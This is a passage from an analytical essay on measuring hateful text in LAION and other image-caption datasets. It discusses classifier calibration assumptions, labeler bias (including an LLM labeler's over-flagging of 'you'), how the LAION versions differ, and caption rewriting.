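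The wrong assumption caused much smaller errors with a strong classifier, with estimates of 53% and 63% when the true rate was 60%. These rates are hundreds of times higher than the rate in the LAION example, so the errors there can't be assumed to be the same size. But pysentimiento ranked hateful tweets poorly in HateDay, and there is no reason to expect it to perform like the strong classifier on captions.

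### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick also applied the method to 2022 comments on news stories on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. They took the same number of comments about each story from every platform, so that no platform would look worse only because divisive stories drew more comments there. They calibrated Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, on about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, each labeled by five crowdworkers, and extrapolated to every week of 2022.

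YouTube had the highest average rate of toxic comments, at 12.9%, followed by Twitter with 9.4% and Reddit with 7.8%. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter was more toxic than Reddit assuming a stable calibration curve, but less toxic assuming stable class-conditional densities. Sampling error was small compared with the difference between the estimates under these two assumptions.

In May 2022 Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. The estimates that assumed a stable calibration curve hardly changed, while the other estimates dropped immediately. Comments on three platforms are unlikely to have become more polite in the same week, so Wu and Resnick count this in favor of assuming a stable calibration curve. The episode is also a reason to score both versions of a dataset with the same fixed copy of a classifier. An auditor can keep a copy of Pysentimiento because it is open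 source.

The calibration curves also differed between platforms. A comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms, even though all three sets of comments were about the same news.

### Which assumption fits alt-text

Wu and Resnick suggest considering the direction of causation. A disease causes symptoms, so sick people may have similar symptoms in two towns even if one town has far more sick people. This favors assuming that class-conditional densities are stable. In hate-speech labeling, readers judge words that are already written, which favors assuming that the calibration curve is stable.

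Alt-text fits the second description, especially when labelers follow a written rule. If we must use one of the two assumptions, a stable calibration curve is the better guess, and the rise in the example would be nearer 11% than 47%. However, Wu and Resnick point out that the curve can shift even when readers judge the same words the same way, because many different captions get the same score. If more of the captions scoring 0.9 in LAION-2B-en are pornographic but not hateful, a smaller share of the captions with that score are hateful. The extra pornographic captions would also raise the false-positive rate, so the other assumption would fail too.

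They propose checking the choice of assumption with a second, independent classifier. The assumption under which both classifiers give similar estimates is more plausible. For alt-text, such agreement would be weak evidence, since two hate detectors may well both mistake pornography for hate.

Labeling new captions from each version makes the choice unnecessary, because each estimate then depends only on captions from its own dataset. Reusing a calibration makes more sense for a long series, such as Wu and Resnick's 52 weeks, than for two or three dataset versions that people will cite for years.

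### When a labeler's errors create a trend

The choice of labeler can reverse a trend. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) examined whether comments become more toxic deeper in a conversation, using 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had already rated. With each level of reply, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowdworkers' ratings but rose by 0.93 points according to ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

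Most of the false rise comes from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that had no second-person word and 51% of those that had four or more. For a single crowdworker, the figures were 6% and 10%. Deeper replies address somebody more often. A second-person word appears in 23% of non-toxic opening comments and 61% of non-toxic comments at least six replies down. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person and changed nothing else, two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

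The standard correction for error rates more than doubled Haiku's rise, to 2.02 points per level. The correction assumes the same error rates at every depth, so it counts the extra false alarms as real and scales them up.

Good overall agreement with people doesn't rule out the problem either. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 instead, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26). Yet toxicity rose with depth in Haiku's ratings and fell in Gemma's and the crowd's. Yue and Vance prove that even a labeler with a kappa of 0.9 could report anything from a clear fall to a clear rise. A thousand human labels, on comments chosen with the help of the model's scores, were enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's ratings showed.

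In a comparison of LAION versions, the dataset version takes the place of reply depth, and pornographic wording could take the place of "you". Yue and Vance's direct test calculates the trend only among comments that people consider harmless, where any trend must come from the labeler. The 500 flagged captions per version would allow the same test. The share of all captions that are false alarms is the Hate Content Rate multiplied by the share of flagged captions that labelers find harmless. In the example, it is about 0.2% in LAION-400M, and it should be the same in LAION-2B-en if the classifier's errors did not change.

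### How the LAION versions differ

Even if fresh labels confirmed a rise, they would not explain it, because LAION changed several things at once:

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest CLIP similarity | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Source pages | Crawled from 2014 to 2021 | Crawl dates unclear; LAION filtered them from September 2021 to January 2022 |
| Language | Described as English, with no language test among the listed filtering steps | English according to CLD3, Google's language detector |
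| Duplicates removed | Rows with the same image address and the same text | Rows with the same image address |
| Filter for illegal content | Keywords and CLIP embeddings | CLIP embeddings |

The change in the CLIP threshold was deliberate. Schuhmann wrote that thresholds of 0.28 or 0.29 had also seemed acceptable in many cases for LAION-400M, but that the team chose the more cautious 0.3.

The crawl dates are harder to determine. LAION has since said that LAION-5B uses Common Crawl data up to September 2022, which cannot be right because the dataset came out in March of that year. The dates matter because newer pages include new political topics and slang. These pages may contain more hate, or the new language may only cause errors in a classifier trained on older tweets.

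Language detection excluded some English captions from LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. Buschek and Thorp, in *Models All The Way Down*, found that CLD3 had classified 34 million captions in LAION-5B as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers. Most of the captions they examined were actually in English or another language. If CLD3 misclassifies English keyword spam or slang more often than ordinary English sentences, LAION-2B-en is missing a disproportionate share of those captions.

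Deduplication affects what counts as a separate row. If fifty pages used the same image URL with fifty different captions, LAION-400M could keep all fifty rows, while the rule for LAION-5B, as Beaumont describes it, would keep only one.

The filter for illegal content may affect the Hate Content Rate the most. For LAION-400M, Schuhmann's team dropped images tagged as sexual or possibly sexual if their text contained words related to children or teenagers. They found that the filtering also removed many harmless rows. Captions of legal pornography often include "teen", so this step probably removed many captions of the kind that pysentimiento flags. The published description of LAION-5B mentions no such keyword step. Part of the rise from 0.298% to 0.344% could therefore come from pornographic captions that the older filter would have removed.

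The number of rows the two datasets share is also uncertain. Schuhmann and colleagues call LAION-400M "a previously released subset of LAION-5B", but the different rules for duplicates make it unlikely that every row carried over. If every row had carried over, the 1.9 billion rows found only in LAION-2B-en would have a Hate Content Rate of about 0.354%, which is 19% higher than the rate for the older rows.

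### Refiltering LAION-2B-en

The looser similarity threshold is easy to test as an explanation, because LAION's metadata gives the CLIP similarity of every row and LAION used the same CLIP model, ViT-B/32, for both datasets. An auditor can delete the rows of LAION-2B-en with a similarity below 0.3 and recalculate the Hate Content Rate. If the rate falls to about 0.298%, the looser threshold is enough to explain the rise, but if it stays near 0.344%, the cause is something else.

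Buschek and Thorp found that 16% of all pairs in LAION-5B are within 0.01 of the similarity threshold, so raising it by 0.01 would remove 937 million pairs. If 30% of the rows in LAION-2B-en have a similarity between 0.28 and 0.3, those rows would need a Hate Content Rate of about 0.45%, about 1.5 times the rate of the other rows, to account for the whole rise. This is possible, since captions that barely fit their pictures are more likely to be spam or abuse, but it is far from certain.

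With millions of scored captions, sampling error would hardly matter, but false alarms still would, so labelers should also read some flagged captions from each side of the 0.3 cutoff. A new audit would have to run the test on the English part of Re-LAION, where safety filtering has removed some of the relevant rows.

Refiltering leaves the other differences in place. A second test compares the datasets row by row, matching on image address and text together, since more than half of the rows in LAION-2B-en share their text with another row. This sorts the rows into those that both versions contain (retained), those only in the older one (removed) and those only in the newer one (added). Let R, D and A be the hateful shares of the retained, removed and added rows. If removed rows make up a share u of the old version and added rows a share w of the new one, the change in prevalence is

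p₂ − p₁ = w(A − R) − u(D − R).

The first term is the effect of the rows LAION added, and the second is the effect of the rows it removed. An auditor could divide the added rows, for example into those with a similarity below 0.3 and those whose images have a high unsafe score, to see which group contributes most.

The method works best for Re-LAION. Each version is a subset of the previous one, so no rows are added, w is zero, and the formula simplifies to u(R − D).

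Sampling the removed and retained rows separately also makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose a new version drops 7% of the rows, roughly the decline in the English part between LAION-5B and Re-LAION's research version. If 2% of the removed rows and 0.2% of the retained ones are hateful, prevalence falls from 0.33% to 0.20%. Random samples of 10,000 rows each from the old and new versions would estimate that fall with a standard error of 0.072 percentage points. Labeling 10,000 removed and 10,000 retained rows instead reduces the standard error to 0.010 points. This is because the retained rows are no longer estimated twice, and the fall is only 7% of the difference between the two groups' rates, so any error in that difference is also multiplied by 0.07.

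### Does hate grow with scale?

Birhane and colleagues conclude from their comparison that "scale exacerbates hateful content". They consistently found more flagged text in the larger dataset across scores and thresholds. They suggest that growth could cause this because, in the rush to reach five billion pairs, LAION's software may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, and LAION relaxed the CLIP threshold.

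This is a reasonable account of how datasets grow in practice. The web has a limited supply of well-matched pictures and captions, so a developer who wants more rows eventually has to accept worse matches. Developers have a reason to want more rows, because a larger dataset can produce a more accurate model. In tests by Schuhmann and colleagues, a CLIP-type model trained on LAION-2B-en classified 75.4% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, compared with 73.9% for one trained on LAION-400M with the same amount of computing.

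Size alone does not change a dataset's Hate Content Rate. A random sample of 413 million rows from LAION-2B-en would be as small as LAION-400M and still have a rate of 0.344%. The rate depends on which rows a developer adds, so a developer who kept the same filters and drew on similar pages could make a dataset five times larger without raising the rate.

Two datasets are also too few to determine the shape of a trend. A straight line through the two LAION rates predicts 0.60% for a dataset of 12.8 billion rows, the size of DataComp CommonPool. A power law, the usual form of a scaling law, fits the same two points equally well but predicts 0.40%. If the false-positive rate differs between the two datasets, there might be no trend at all.

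A better test would vary dataset size while holding the rest of the method constant. An auditor could raise the similarity threshold for LAION-2B-en in steps, from 0.28 to 0.29, 0.30 and so on, and estimate prevalence at each step. The resulting datasets would share the same crawl, language detector and safety filter. CommonPool, whose metadata includes scores from the same CLIP model, could extend the series to pairs that LAION would have rejected. If prevalence rose steadily as the threshold fell, that would support the claim that loosening the filter to grow a dataset increases the prevalence of hate. The test would not cover growth by other means, such as crawling more pages.

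Repeating the audit with other detectors, as Birhane and colleagues recommend, would test only whether the result depends on the classifier. Even if all the detectors agreed, the comparison would still cover the same two datasets.

### When machines rewrite the captions

Comparing alt-text is simplest when models train on alt-text, but many no longer do. Oh and colleagues call machine-written captions standard for training text-to-image models. Their collection has new captions for about 490 million images, including about 107 million from LAION subsets. They check the captions for detail, accuracy and repetitive wording, but not for hate.

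PixelProse is one of the few rewritten datasets with a published before-and-after figure for harmful text. Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Prose*, had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision describe more than 16 million images from CommonPool and two smaller web datasets. They then ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, on the old and new captions with a low threshold of 0.2:

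| Detoxify category | Original captions | New captions |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.75% | 0.13% |
| Insult | 0.26% | 0.06% |
| Identity attack | 0.07% | below 0.01% |
| Threat | 0.04% | below 0.01% |

The flagged share fell by more than 80%, even though the new captions are five times as long and so have more room for an offensive phrase. Identity attacks, the category closest to hate speech, fell to almost zero.

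The direction of the change is believable, because a model asked to describe a photograph is unlikely to insult the person in it, but the exact size is less certain. Singla and colleagues do not report checking the flagged captions by hand, so both columns show apparent prevalence, and Detoxify's errors probably differ between the two kinds of text. Oh and colleagues found that every PixelProse caption they examined opened with a stock phrase such as "This image displays", unlike the online comments Detoxify was trained on. If most of the remaining 0.13% are false alarms, the true decline is larger.

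The original captions are also cleaner than raw alt-text. One source already excluded profane captions, and another excluded Reddit posts marked as unsafe. Gemini also refused some images. The drop from 0.75% to 0.13% therefore can't be applied to LAION.

Rewriting captions doesn't keep out all hateful words. Singla and colleagues told Gemini to copy any text visible in the picture, so the new captions contain more phone numbers and email addresses than the old ones. A slur on a placard could enter a caption in the same way, though a labeler might count "a sign that reads..." as a report of hate rather than an expression of it. Some of the prompts also included the original alt-text to help Gemini with names and places, so hateful words in the alt-text could carry over into the new caption.

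When developers replace some alt-text with machine-written captions, the prevalence of hateful text in the alt-text and in the captions used for training can move in opposite directions. Suppose hateful alt-text rises from 0.14% in one version of a dataset to 0.21% in the next. Developers trained only on alt-text with the first version, but with the second they use alt-text 20% of the time and machine-written captions, 0.02% of which are hateful, the other 80%. The hateful share of training exposures is then 0.2 × 0.21% + 0.8 × 0.02%, or about 0.06%, which is less than half the earlier 0.14% even though hateful alt-text became more common.

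The alt-text trend still matters for models that train on the original text, as CLIP-type models often do, and for anyone deciding how to filter the next crawl. Hateful alt-text can also affect a model that never sees it. LAION selected its rows by how well the alt-text matched the picture, so a picture with a well-matched hateful caption is in the dataset because of that caption, and it stays there after a machine-written caption replaces the original.
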